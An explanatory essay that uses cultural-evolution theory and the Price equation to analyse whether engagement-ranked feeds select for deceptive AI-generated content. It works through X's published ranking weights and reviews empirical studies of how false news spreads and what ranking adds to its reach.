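# Engagement optimization as a selection process for deceptive synthetic content

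## In what sense does a social media feed select content?

Engagement optimization means ordering a social media feed so that each user sees the posts they are most likely to react to. Engagement is the set of reactions a platform can measure: likes, reposts, replies, clicks and watch time. When someone opens the app, software called a recommender gathers a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers, and predicts how likely the person is to react to each. It combines these predictions into an engagement score for each post, using weights that differ between platforms and change over time, and sorts the posts by score. The user never sees most of the pool. Acerbi (2023), in *Digital Culture*, a survey of how cultural evolution research can contribute to the study of online media, calls this control over what people see "a radical cultural evolutionary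 novelty".

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video made wholly or largely by generative AI, which is software that learns patterns from a very large body of human work and produces new material on request. Much of this content is not deceptive. Content is deceptive when it leads its audience to believe something false, whether or not its maker cares if they believe it.

Many people who make deceptive synthetic images do not care whether the images are true. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, found that the spammers and scammers they studied seemed to want profit or clout rather than to push an ideology. Facebook's feed sometimes recommended their unlabelled images to people who did not follow the pages and did not realise the images were AI-generated. Such a spammer would presumably post a true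 picture just as readily if it drew as many comments.

Biologists are familiar with unintentional deception. Male sparrows have a patch of plumage, called a status badge, that signals how well they fight, and a weak bird with an impressive badge misleads its rivals without intending to. *How online misinformation works* (2025) uses this example and adds that other sparrows harass, fight or exclude a bird whose badge turns out to be misleading. This punishment may stop false badges from evolving, provided it harms the bird more than the bluff helps it.

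In philosophy, Fallis (2015) reached a similar position in *What Is Disinformation?*, which defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading. This definition does not require a liar, because a thing can acquire a function through evolution as well as through a designer's intent, as the Social Science Research Council explains in a review of such definitions. Suppose a page owner posts twenty AI images, notices that the ones people mistake for photographs get the most comments, and makes more like those. After a few rounds, most of the images on the page pass for photographs, and they were selected for that reason, even if nobody planned to deceive anyone.

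### Sorting, and what has to be added to it

The recommender carries out only one of the two processes in the page owner's story. *Cultural Selection* (Lewens, 2024) retells an example from the theorist George Price in which a shopper picks some apples from a greengrocer's batch and leaves the rest. If the shopper prefers red apples, the average apple in the bag is redder than the average apple in the batch. This is selection, even though no apple has reproduced. A recommender does at least this much whenever it fills a screen, because the mix of posts that people see differs from the mix that people made.

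Sorting alone does not produce cumulative change, however. If the shopper comes back tomorrow to the same kind of batch, the bag will be as red as it was today. For change to accumulate, the results of one round have to affect the supply for the next. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the standard conditions for a population that renews itself by reproduction: its members vary, they differ in fitness, and offspring resemble their parents.

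Each condition has a counterpart online. Variation comes from competing versions of a post or format that differ in wording, picture or claim, and a generator can produce dozens of them. Their success differs because the feed ranks them and gives some more exposure than others. Inheritance comes partly from the repost button, which copies a post exactly, and partly from makers who see what did well and produce more of it. Acerbi points out that sharing is an easy, fast and accurate form of copying that hardly existed before, and that people who post are sensitive to the reactions they get. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) similarly describes language models and recommenders as products of culture that now filter and recombine it automatically.

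A variant's fitness is the number of copies or imitations it leaves in the next round, relative to its rivals. Selection is a change in the mix of content that occurs because some variants get more exposure or more copies than others. Both differences usually result from content bias, a tendency to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of content because of what it contains. A post may draw more reactions because it is disgusting or alarming, and the recommender, which learns from reactions, will then show it more widely. Acerbi thinks we should expect this amplification from a platform designed to keep its users, but he is not sure it works in practice, since bad news already holds people's attention and too much of it could put them off.

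### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and computer engineer who turned to evolutionary theory late in life, found a way to write down exactly how much of a change is due to selection. In words: the change in a population's average trait equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, plus the average change that the trait undergoes in copying (counting much-copied originals more heavily), both divided by average fitness. In symbols,

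Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where z is the trait of each original, w its fitness, Δz the difference between its copies and itself, and a bar marks an average. Cov(w, z)/w̄ is the selection term. It is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. E(wΔz)/w̄ measures transmission bias, systematic change in a variant while people retell or copy it. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, like many psychologists, uses "transmission bias" for people's preferences about what and whom to copy, which mostly belong in the selection term.)

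The derivation takes three lines of algebra, and *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) goes through it. Each original contributes copies in proportion to w, and those copies have the trait value z + Δz, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average z̄ leaves (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄, which is the covariance of w and z divided by average fitness, plus E(wΔz)/w̄.

If 10 of the 100 posts in a feed are false, and each false post gets 1.5 times the reach of an accurate one, the false posts have 15 units of reach and the accurate posts have 90. If makers then produce the next 100 posts by copying what they saw, in proportion to reach, the false share rises from 10% to 15/105, or 14.3%.

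The equation gives the same change. Here z is 1 for a false post and 0 for an accurate one, so z̄ = 0.10. Average fitness w̄ is 1.05. The covariance of fitness and z is 0.15 − (1.05 × 0.10) = 0.045. Dividing by 1.05 gives 0.043, which raises the false share from 10% to 14.3%. The transmission term is zero because posts are copied faithfully. If nothing else changes, each further round multiplies the ratio of false to accurate posts by 1.5, so the false share rises to 20%, 27%, 36% and, after the fifth round, about 46%.

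These numbers are illustrative, and the starting share is probably too high. Acerbi cites estimates, all from before the spread of generative AI, that misinformation makes up between 0.15% and 5% of what circulates on social media. The starting share matters a good deal because it determines the variance of the trait, which is small when nearly all posts are accurate. Gardner shows that the covariance equals the slope of fitness on the trait times this variance, which is 0.5 × 0.09 in this example. A feed that starts at 1% false, with the same advantage of 1.5, reaches only 7% after five rounds.

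The five-round figure of 46% also assumes that the advantage stays at 1.5. That assumption does not come from the equation, which is an identity that holds for any round that has already happened and does not predict the next. Audiences may learn, and if users grow warier and the extra reach halves each round (1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125 and so on), the false share after five rounds is 20%. Models of competing content are built largely to improve on such assumptions.

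The other large assumption is that copying is faithful, and relaxing it can reverse the result. If 30% of the copies that makers base on false posts come out accurate, because the maker checks the claim or drops the doubtful part, the transmission term is −0.043. This exactly cancels the selection term, and the false share stays at 10%. With more correction than that, the false share falls even though the feed favours false posts. Copying can also introduce falsehoods. If false posts have no advantage in reach, but just under 5% of the copies of accurate posts gain a falsehood in the rewriting, the false share again rises from 10% to 14.3% in one round, without any selection.

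Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, made this point by simulating 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each learner picked up a style from five singers of the previous generation, and Nettle tracked how unpredictable the songs were. In one run, learners preferred singers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, they preferred virtuosos with complicated songs but still simplified what they heard. Songs became steadily simpler along almost identical curves in all three runs, even though selection pushed towards complexity throughout the third.

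A rising share of false posts would not, by itself, show that a feed selects for falsehood. To show that, a researcher would need to know which posts were false, how many copies each post left, and how the copies differed from their originals. Platforms can easily measure reach, but copies are harder to trace because imitating a successful video leaves no record of the source. Even a clear positive covariance between falsehood and number of copies would leave open what the audience had responded to. A ranking based only on predicted reactions does not measure truth, so false posts can gain only through an associated quality, such as novelty or outrage, and an accurate post with the same quality would gain as much. The covariance also would not establish that the platform was responsible. Acerbi argues that this requires a comparison with how the same material spreads offline or without the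 feature in question.

There has been some progress in measuring selection where good records exist. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* (2022) applies the Price equation to the traits of online communities, and *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* (2023) uses it to compare selection pressures in collaborative projects. The first treats the equation's transmission term as random change, while the second allows for people who modify what they inherit in a consistent direction. The second interpretation seems much safer for deceptive content, since people rarely embellish stories at random.

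### Copying or reconstruction?

Some researchers doubt that copying is the right place to start. Cultural attraction theory, which grew out of the anthropologist Dan Sperber's work in the 1990s, holds that people mostly rebuild ideas from partial evidence, using what they already know and want. Claidière and colleagues give the example of a student who writes a word correctly in her notes after the lecturer misspells it on the board. If every student does this, the correct spelling is stable even though none of them copied the lecturer faithfully. An attractor is a form on which many people's reconstructions converge.

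*Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, 2018) stresses that an attractor is a statistical pattern, like life expectancy, and explains nothing until someone identifies the causes of the convergence. One of its examples is the scientifically unsupported belief that genetically modified food is a health risk. The paper suggests that people keep arriving at this belief because genetic modification offends common intuitions about what makes a living thing the kind of thing it is. If so, the belief could be widespread even if nobody were especially good at spreading it.

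Claidière and colleagues also use a table showing how many items of each type one item of a given type will cause in the next round. If types produce only their own kind, the table describes ordinary selection, so they call selection a special case of attraction. The feed above fits this case, with 1.5 and 1 on the table's diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their worked example is the Latin word "data" entering English. Speakers who say "dar-ta" and speakers who say "day-ta" each produce five more of their own kind. Each "dar-ta" speaker also produces four who say "day-ta", which suits English phonology better, while each "day-ta" speaker produces only 0.1 who say "dar-ta". If one speaker in a thousand says "day-ta" at the start, 86% do after 40 rounds.

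The usual reply is that the Price equation already covers all this in its transmission term. That is correct as arithmetic. For "data", the selection term is negative because a "dar-ta" speaker leaves nine descendants, counting both pronunciations, while a "day-ta" speaker leaves only 5.1. The transmission term is positive and outweighs the selection term until "day-ta" reaches its ceiling. Nettle's virtuoso case follows the same pattern.

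Lewens gives two good reasons to think the reply does not settle the dispute. To apply the equation, one must establish who descends from whom before measuring how alike they are, and in culture these questions tend to be hard to separate. He imagines someone whose behaviour so shocks onlookers that they deliberately do the opposite. The online equivalent would be a false post that provokes thirty corrections. If the corrections count as its offspring, the post has very high fitness and a very strong transmission bias towards the truth, which is a strange way to describe a post that failed to spread its claim. If they are excluded because they don't resemble the post, then resemblance has determined parentage, and the equation's two terms no longer measure separate things.

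Lewens's other reason is that the selection term can include the effects of reconstruction. Suppose two makers see the same hit video and each ask an image generator for something similar, and the generator's built-in tendencies push both results towards the look of the original. The copies match the original, so the transmission term is zero and the whole change is counted as selection, though the generator caused much of it.

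Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, report common agreement that selection and attraction can both play a part in principle. The two camps now disagree about how much each contributes and how they fit together. Nettle would reserve "Darwinian" for cases with clear lines of descent in which selection plays a prominent part. By that test, a feed is more Darwinian than most of culture in one respect, because a repost has a single known parent and matches it exactly. Acerbi (2025), in *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction*, places much of his own work in the attraction camp but explains the share button in terms of copying.

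Remakes are different because a creator who uses a generator to rework last week's successful format may draw on dozens of posts at once, and both the creator and the software will change what they take. If false content becomes more common through remakes, the cause could be the ranking or the rewriting, and a platform that changed its engagement score would directly alter only the ranking.

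## What does an engagement score reward?

Outsiders know more about the engagement score on X, formerly Twitter, than about any other platform's. X published much of the code behind its For You feed in March 2023 and the code of a rebuilt system in January 2026. In August 2026 it added more of the new code and the ranking weights. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, examined the 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found the standard kind of engagement prediction system that most major platforms use. X's code is therefore a fair guide to the general design of other feeds, but not to the numbers they use.

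### From hundreds of millions of posts to one screen

Twitter explained on its engineering blog in 2023 that when someone opened the app, its software first cut a pool of hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500 candidates. On average, half came from accounts the user followed and half from strangers. For the followed accounts, a logistic regression (a simple statistical model that needs little enough computing to run on a great many posts) ranked recent posts and passed on the top ones. Engineers call this step light ranking. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) places it after the candidates are gathered, but in Twitter's own account it is part of gathering them.

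Finding suitable posts by strangers was harder. The software drew on posts that the user's contacts, and people with similar interests, had reacted to. It also sorted users and posts into about 145,000 overlapping communities, and a post's tie to a community grew stronger as more members liked the post. Reactions therefore affected which posts became candidates before the software computed any scores, and a stranger's post with no likes probably had little chance of becoming one.

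A much larger model, the heavy ranker, then evaluated the candidates. It was a neural network with about 48 million parameters, which Twitter trained continuously on users' interactions. For each candidate, it estimated the probability that the user would react in each of ten ways. The software combined these estimates into a score and sorted the posts by it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the 2025 version of the code, in which filters also remove some posts, including those that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that other software has flagged as unsafe.

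The 2026 system keeps the same overall design but uses new components. Its ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* describes it as based on the company's Grok model. *Machine learning at scale*, an engineer's newsletter, concludes that X dropped the light-ranking step and sends about 1,500 candidates straight to the transformer. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned guide based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, gives a pool of a few thousand posts and about 60 predictions per post. The system keeps 50 posts after scoring and shows the user 35, which leaves spares in case later visibility checks remove some.

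### Adding up the predictions

Both generations of the system compute the core of the score in the same way:

S = Σ w_k p_k

Here p_k is the predicted probability that this user will have reaction k to the post, and w_k is the weight that the platform gives that reaction. Landian News, in *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, listed the ten weights that Twitter published in 2023:

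| Predicted reaction | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1.0 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75.0 |
| Click through to a profile | 12.0 |
| Click that Twitter counted as good (two versions) | 11.0 and 10.0 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74.0 |
| Report | −369.0 |

Suppose one user's candidates include a stranger's dramatic picture of a flooded airport and a neighbour's question about the town's flood defences. The ranker gives the picture a probability of 0.5 for a like, 0.3 for a repost and 0.02 for a reply. For the question, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. (Real ones are far lower, but dividing them all by the same number would not change the order.) Leaving the other reactions aside, the scores under the 2023 weights are:

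Picture: (0.5 × 0.5) + (1.0 × 0.3) + (13.5 × 0.02) = 0.82

Question: (0.5 × 0.1) + (1.0 × 0.05) + (13.5 × 0.05) = 0.775

The picture ranks higher, although the user is two and a half times as likely to answer the question.

X added the working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026, the date given in Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). The reply weight had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0, as Li and Gao note, while a like still counted for 0.5. A report now had a weight of −234, and copying a post's link, which had no separate weight in the 2023 list, had a weight of 20. These changes widen the picture's lead over the question. Likes and replies now contribute 0.35 to the picture's score and 0.30 to the question's. The picture is also more likely to be reposted, so it scores higher whatever positive weight reposts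 have.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* found an exception for friends, a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. If the user and the neighbour do, the question gets 1.05 from likes and replies alone and almost certainly beats the picture. X seems to have shifted its reward for conversation from strangers to friends, so quick reactions play a larger part in deciding which strangers' posts people see.

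A reaction's weight can reflect its rarity as well as how much X values it. A reply has ten times the weight of a like. Li and Gao presume that X weights replies heavily because they are a better sign of quality, but a comment in the 2026 code also explains that some reactions are rare and need a large weight to affect the score at all. Replies were rare in Li and Gao's collection of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election, where the average post had 2,108 views, 39 likes, 8 reposts and 4 replies. If we treat these averages as probabilities per view, replies contributed about 0.024 to a typical score under the 2023 weights, likes 0.009 and reposts 0.004. With the reply weight at 5.0, replies contribute about 0.009, roughly the same as likes.

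The weights apply to predicted reactions, not to reactions that have already happened. After the August release, many people mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the score uses the probability that this viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny. Past reactions matter indirectly, through the data on which X trains the ranker.

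After adding up a post's score, the 2026 software makes several adjustments. It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, so a stranger's post needs a score a third higher to tie with an original post from a followed account. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and the share never falls below 25%. The software can also raise one post to about fifteenth place if it has fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. Someone testing fifty variants of a post would presumably do better to spread them across many small accounts than to publish them all from one.

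Reach depends on more than the adjusted score. Narayanan points out that Twitter multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four in 2023, and that their reach could have grown by a factor of less than two or more than four, because it also depends on how users respond and how the software then responds to them. In the Price equation's terms, the score influences a variant's fitness but does not equal it.

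Published code is limited evidence of how a platform ranks posts. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's 2025 code relies on a model, service, list or setting that the release left out. The August 2026 release filled some of the gaps, including the weights. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker, according to an excerpt of the report on Slashdot. Outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the same code with the same settings.

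### Engagement fungibility

In the example, the picture's reply probability is three percentage points lower than the question's, which lowers its score by 0.405 under the 2023 weights. The picture makes up the loss because its like probability is 40 points higher, which adds 0.2, and its repost probability is 25 points higher, which adds 0.25. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility, meaning that predicted reactions of one kind can replace missing reactions of another at a fixed rate.

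Their definition separates fast reactions, such as likes and reposts, from slow ones, such as replies and quotes (reposts with a comment added). The division comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which distinguishes quick, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Write Φ for any rule that turns predictions into a score. The rate at which a fast reaction j replaces a slow reaction i is

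ρ_ij = (∂Φ/∂p_j) / (∂Φ/∂p_i)

that is, the gain in score from a little more of j, divided by the gain from a little more of i. A rule is fungible if every such rate is positive and stays the same whatever the predictions are. For a weighted sum, the rate is simply w_j/w_i. For likes and replies in 2023 it was 0.5/13.5, or 27 likes to one reply, and the August 2026 weights make it ten to one.

The ratio of the weights sets how many likes or reposts make up for one reply. Changing the weights changes that number, but enough likes or reposts can still make up for fewer replies unless both have zero weight. With the other 2023 weights unchanged, the question would outscore the picture at any reply weight above 15. At a reply weight of 20, for example, the question scores 1.10 and the picture 0.95. But a more popular picture, with probabilities of 0.7 for a like and 0.4 for a repost and the same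 reply probability as the first picture, scores 1.15 and beats the question.

Li and Gao prove a more general result, that every fungible rule orders posts exactly as some weighted sum does. If the exchange rates never vary, the combinations of predictions that earn a given score form a flat surface, and the surfaces for different scores are parallel, just as they are for a weighted sum. Squaring the sum or taking its logarithm changes the scores but not the order of the posts. A platform would have to let the exchange rates vary to make its rule non-fungible, for instance by giving likes little weight when the ranker predicts very few replies. Li and Gao simulate a gate of this sort.

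The probability of a like can replace only a limited amount of reply probability, because no probability exceeds 1. Even a like that was certain could replace only 3.7 percentage points of reply probability under the 2023 weights, and can replace ten under the 2026 weights. This limit matters little in practice, because the average post in the election data drew a reply from about 0.2% of views.

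Fungibility does not favour falsehood by itself, but it can if false posts draw a larger share of their reactions from the fast class. Li and Gao have some evidence that they do. They compared posts linking to mainstream news with posts linking to low-credibility sources, which are publishers that raters judge to be often inaccurate. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of reactions to the low-credibility posts and 46.4% of reactions to the mainstream posts. This difference may not extend to synthetic content, because only 2.2% of the posts in the data link to a publisher in either group, and an AI-generated picture with no link has no rating.

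Calling replies "slow" also makes them sound better than they are. Writing a reply takes more effort than tapping a heart, but the reply may be an insult or "this is fake". If false posts on some topic drew more arguments than accurate posts did, a high reply weight would help the false posts.

### What a reaction leaves out

Other large platforms use different signals within the same general design. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) found that the platforms' algorithms, though proprietary, share common principles. Meta's description of Facebook fits this. The company writes that it gathers all the posts a user could see and considers "thousands of 'signals'" to predict which ones will interest the user. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists how long the user will spend looking at a post among the significant predictions. Users can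 press "Show more" or "Show less" to temporarily raise or lower the scores of a post and others like it.

Time spent looking is a passive signal, since the user doesn't have to press anything. In 2023 Narayanan was glad to find that Twitter apparently did not use it, because optimizing for it would amplify trashy content that people can't help staring at even if they would never repost it. By August 2026 X had added it, with a weight of 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing. On the rough averages above, a little over two seconds of viewing adds as much to a score as a typical post's chance of a like. This comparison is only arithmetic on the weights, and it could change depending on how X's model scales its predictions. A picture strange enough that people stop to work out whether it is real would do well on this signal.

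None of these signals measures truth. Reports come closest, since Facebook lets users report a post as false news and X lowers the score of a post that it expects a viewer to report. But people report posts for many reasons, and they report a post as false only if they already doubt it. A convincing fake gives most viewers no reason to doubt it, so the penalty is weakest for the most successful deceptions. The score also counts a predicted reply the same way whether it corrects the post or thanks the poster, so a false post that provokes an argument may gain from the people trying to correct it.

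Reactions are also an imperfect record of what people want. Within two sentences, Meta's explanation moves from "content you'll find most relevant and valuable" to content "you're most likely to engage with", as if these were the same. They often are, because people like posts by friends and reply to questions that interest them. But people also repost headlines without reading the articles, or stare at a quarrel and later wish they hadn't. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

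A platform can try to close this gap by asking people what they think of their feeds, and X's 2026 code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey. Surveys may well reveal regret over a wasted half hour, but they are less likely to reveal deception, because people can regret being fooled only once they know about it. Someone who admires a photograph of an elaborate wood carving without realising that an image generator made it will like the post, and would also rate it well in a survey. If they learn the truth a week later, they may feel cheated, but by then the ranker has probably learned from the like.

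## Does ranking by engagement favour falsehoods, or would people spread them anyway?

The person who admired the wood carving would presumably have liked it in any feed that showed it. People who complain that social media favours falsehood may mean that users react more to false posts than to accurate ones, that ranking gives false posts more reach than a chronological feed would, or that ranking changes what users believe. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and few studies test more than one. Selection depends on reactions and reach rather than on belief, because a post can be copied thousands of times without changing anyone's mind.

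### Reactions to false news

Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published the best-known evidence on how people react to false news in *Science* in 2018. They followed about 126,000 rumour cascades (a tweet and all the retweets that descend from it) on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, and relied on six fact-checking organisations to determine which rumours were true. *Quantification of the propagation of rumors on social media* (2020) recounts their finding that false news was 70% more likely to be shared than true news. *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), a survey of the field, adds that false news reached the same number of people six times as fast. It also spread from person to person, not just from a few accounts with huge audiences.

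Ranking is unlikely to explain all of this. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) dates Twitter's ranked feed to 2016, so for most of those years users saw the newest tweets first. However, Twitter grew a good deal in that time, so the later years may account for a disproportionate share of the rumours.

Other researchers have since narrowed the finding. False cascades also ran deeper than true ones, but *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) notes that size largely explains such differences in structure, since false cascades were bigger and bigger cascades tend to be deeper whatever they are about. *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* (2023) points out an exception among the most popular claims, where the top 1% of true claims produced more cascades per claim than false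 ones did. A claim's fitness includes all its cascades, so the most successful true claims may have been copied more than the false ones.

The sample is also unusual because it contains only rumours that fact-checkers thought worth investigating. According to *A Kernel of Truth* (2020), Vosoughi and colleagues got the same result with a second set of rumours that independent labellers, rather than fact-checkers, had identified and judged. This reduces the concern that fact-checkers choose unrepresentative falsehoods. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) are concerned instead about the true claims, which fact-checkers pick because they seem important or controversial. These claims are therefore a poor guide to how accurate news in general spreads.

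Mosleh and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting every post they could find that linked to a rated news site. The nearly 11 million posts, most of them from January 2024, came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Each site had a quality score based on ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They then compared posts by the same account, which removes differences between accounts in follower numbers or skill at writing catchy posts. On all seven platforms, an account's links to lower-quality sites drew more likes and reshares than its links to higher-quality ones. Links to the lowest-quality sites drew roughly 7% more than links to the highest-quality sites.

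The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order and does not rank them by engagement. Mosleh and colleagues think that users may simply prefer novel, negative or moralising material. But the difference came more from a few prominent outlets, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, whose links drew unusually few reactions, than from low-quality sites, which did not seem especially appealing. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for paywalls.

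A comparison between accounts can give the opposite result. In the 2024 election data that Li and Gao used, tweets linking to low-credibility sources averaged about a third as many views as tweets linking to mainstream news, and they also drew less engagement. Li and Gao therefore compared reply shares only among tweets with the same total engagement. Those totals are nearly equal by design, so they are not evidence that the two kinds of source do equally well.

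Low-credibility tweets averaged fewer replies than the mainstream tweets they were matched with (1.6 against 2.1) but more reposts (3.7 against 3.2), and both kinds averaged about eight likes. These differences produced the gap in reply shares mentioned earlier (33.0% against 46.4%), which was calculated without likes.

The studies are compatible if links to mainstream news come more often from accounts with large followings, which seems likely. They also address different questions about selection. A page owner deciding what to post next looks at how their own posts have done, so the comparison within accounts describes their incentive. The content of the feed depends on the comparison between accounts, where mainstream outlets are well ahead. Mosleh and colleagues likewise found that high-quality news was far more common than low-quality news and drew far more engagement in total.

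Both studies rate publishers, not individual claims. *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) points out that this method misses false rumours from influential people and new websites, and misclassifies false stories on reputable sites. Low-quality sites also publish plenty of accurate stories. The 7% therefore measures how much more people react to a type of publisher, and the figure for false claims could be higher or lower.

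### What ranking adds to reach

To find out what ranking adds, researchers have to compare a ranked feed with the feed the same person would otherwise have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this on Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They preregistered the audit, committing to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data.

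A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each of 806 American users. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Each user then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets typically differed from one another). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards a political out-group, and users felt somewhat worse about their own out-group after reading them. The language model GPT-4 labelled the same tweets and produced a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the users' own politics distorted their answers.

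Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. When the researchers re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by these stated wishes, anger and hostility fell. However, the hostility that disappeared was mostly aimed at the reader's own side, so people seem to object less to insults aimed at the other side.

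Milli and colleagues' audit is good evidence that Twitter's ranking favoured anger and hostility, but not that it favoured falsehood, because they did not check whether the tweets were true.

The audit may also understate the effect of ranking. Ranking influences the chronological feed too, because people follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and the people who run those accounts may have learned to write what does well there. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

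Gauthier and colleagues carried out a longer experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They paid active American users to stay on either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks, with the choice made at random, and 4,965 people completed it. Several hundred of them also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
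|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking reduced news organisations' share of the feed by 58% and increased activists' share by 27%. Posts in the ranked feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, although part of this gap must arise because the newest posts have had little time to collect likes. The study did not check whether the posts were accurate. Showing more activists and fewer news organisations would increase the share of falsehoods if activists post more of them, which is plausible but would have to be measured separately.

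Li and Gao cite a 2024 audit by Corsi as an example of research that documents the amplification of low-credibility sources on X. Mosleh and colleagues could count views only on X, where an account's lower-quality links got more views than its higher-quality ones. But the relationship between quality and views was a fifth as strong as that between quality and engagement, so the extra reactions did not bring a proportional increase in audience. They suggest that X's ranking may hold back lower-quality links because some groups of users never react to them, or that the people who repost them may have few followers.

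Facebook's ranking seems to have reduced the reach of untrustworthy sources in 2020. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta around that year's US election, which moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months. On both Facebook and Instagram, these users saw more untrustworthy content than people who kept the ranked feed. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed.

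Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* explains that Meta's ranking pushes down sources that repeatedly share misinformation. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with engagement ranking plus a penalty for those sources. It could not show the effect of engagement ranking without the penalty, which is what matters for a platform that has no such rule or for a new source that has not yet been penalized. A spammer who opens a new page for AI-generated pictures would presumably start with no record of sharing misinformation.

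The size of the difference is also in dispute. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed during the experiment, after the election, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate set of Facebook data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They conclude that these changes may account for a considerable part of the 40.9%.

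The emergency changes probably do not account for the whole difference. The ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, or 0.591 times as much. If the changes had cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% for the whole three months, then without them it would have had 0.591/0.76, or 0.78 times as much as the chronological feed, which is still 22% less. The estimate is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and the changes did not cover the whole experiment.

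### Does ranking change what people believe?

In one of the Meta experiments, Guess and colleagues detected no significant effect of the chronological feed on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment from the 2020 election, in which researchers cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70%. The reduction had no measurable effect on a long list of preregistered outcomes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such material.

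There was little untrustworthy content to cut for most people, since it made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% on Instagram, according to the University of Technology Sydney article *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). But 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. For the most exposed 2.5%, it made up about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups. An average over all users is a poor guide to this group, so the absence of an effect among heavily exposed participants is more informative than the average.

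Gauthier and colleagues did find that moving from X's chronological feed to its ranked feed changed some political attitudes. People who switched became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party allegiance and their dislike of the other party did not change. People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their views.

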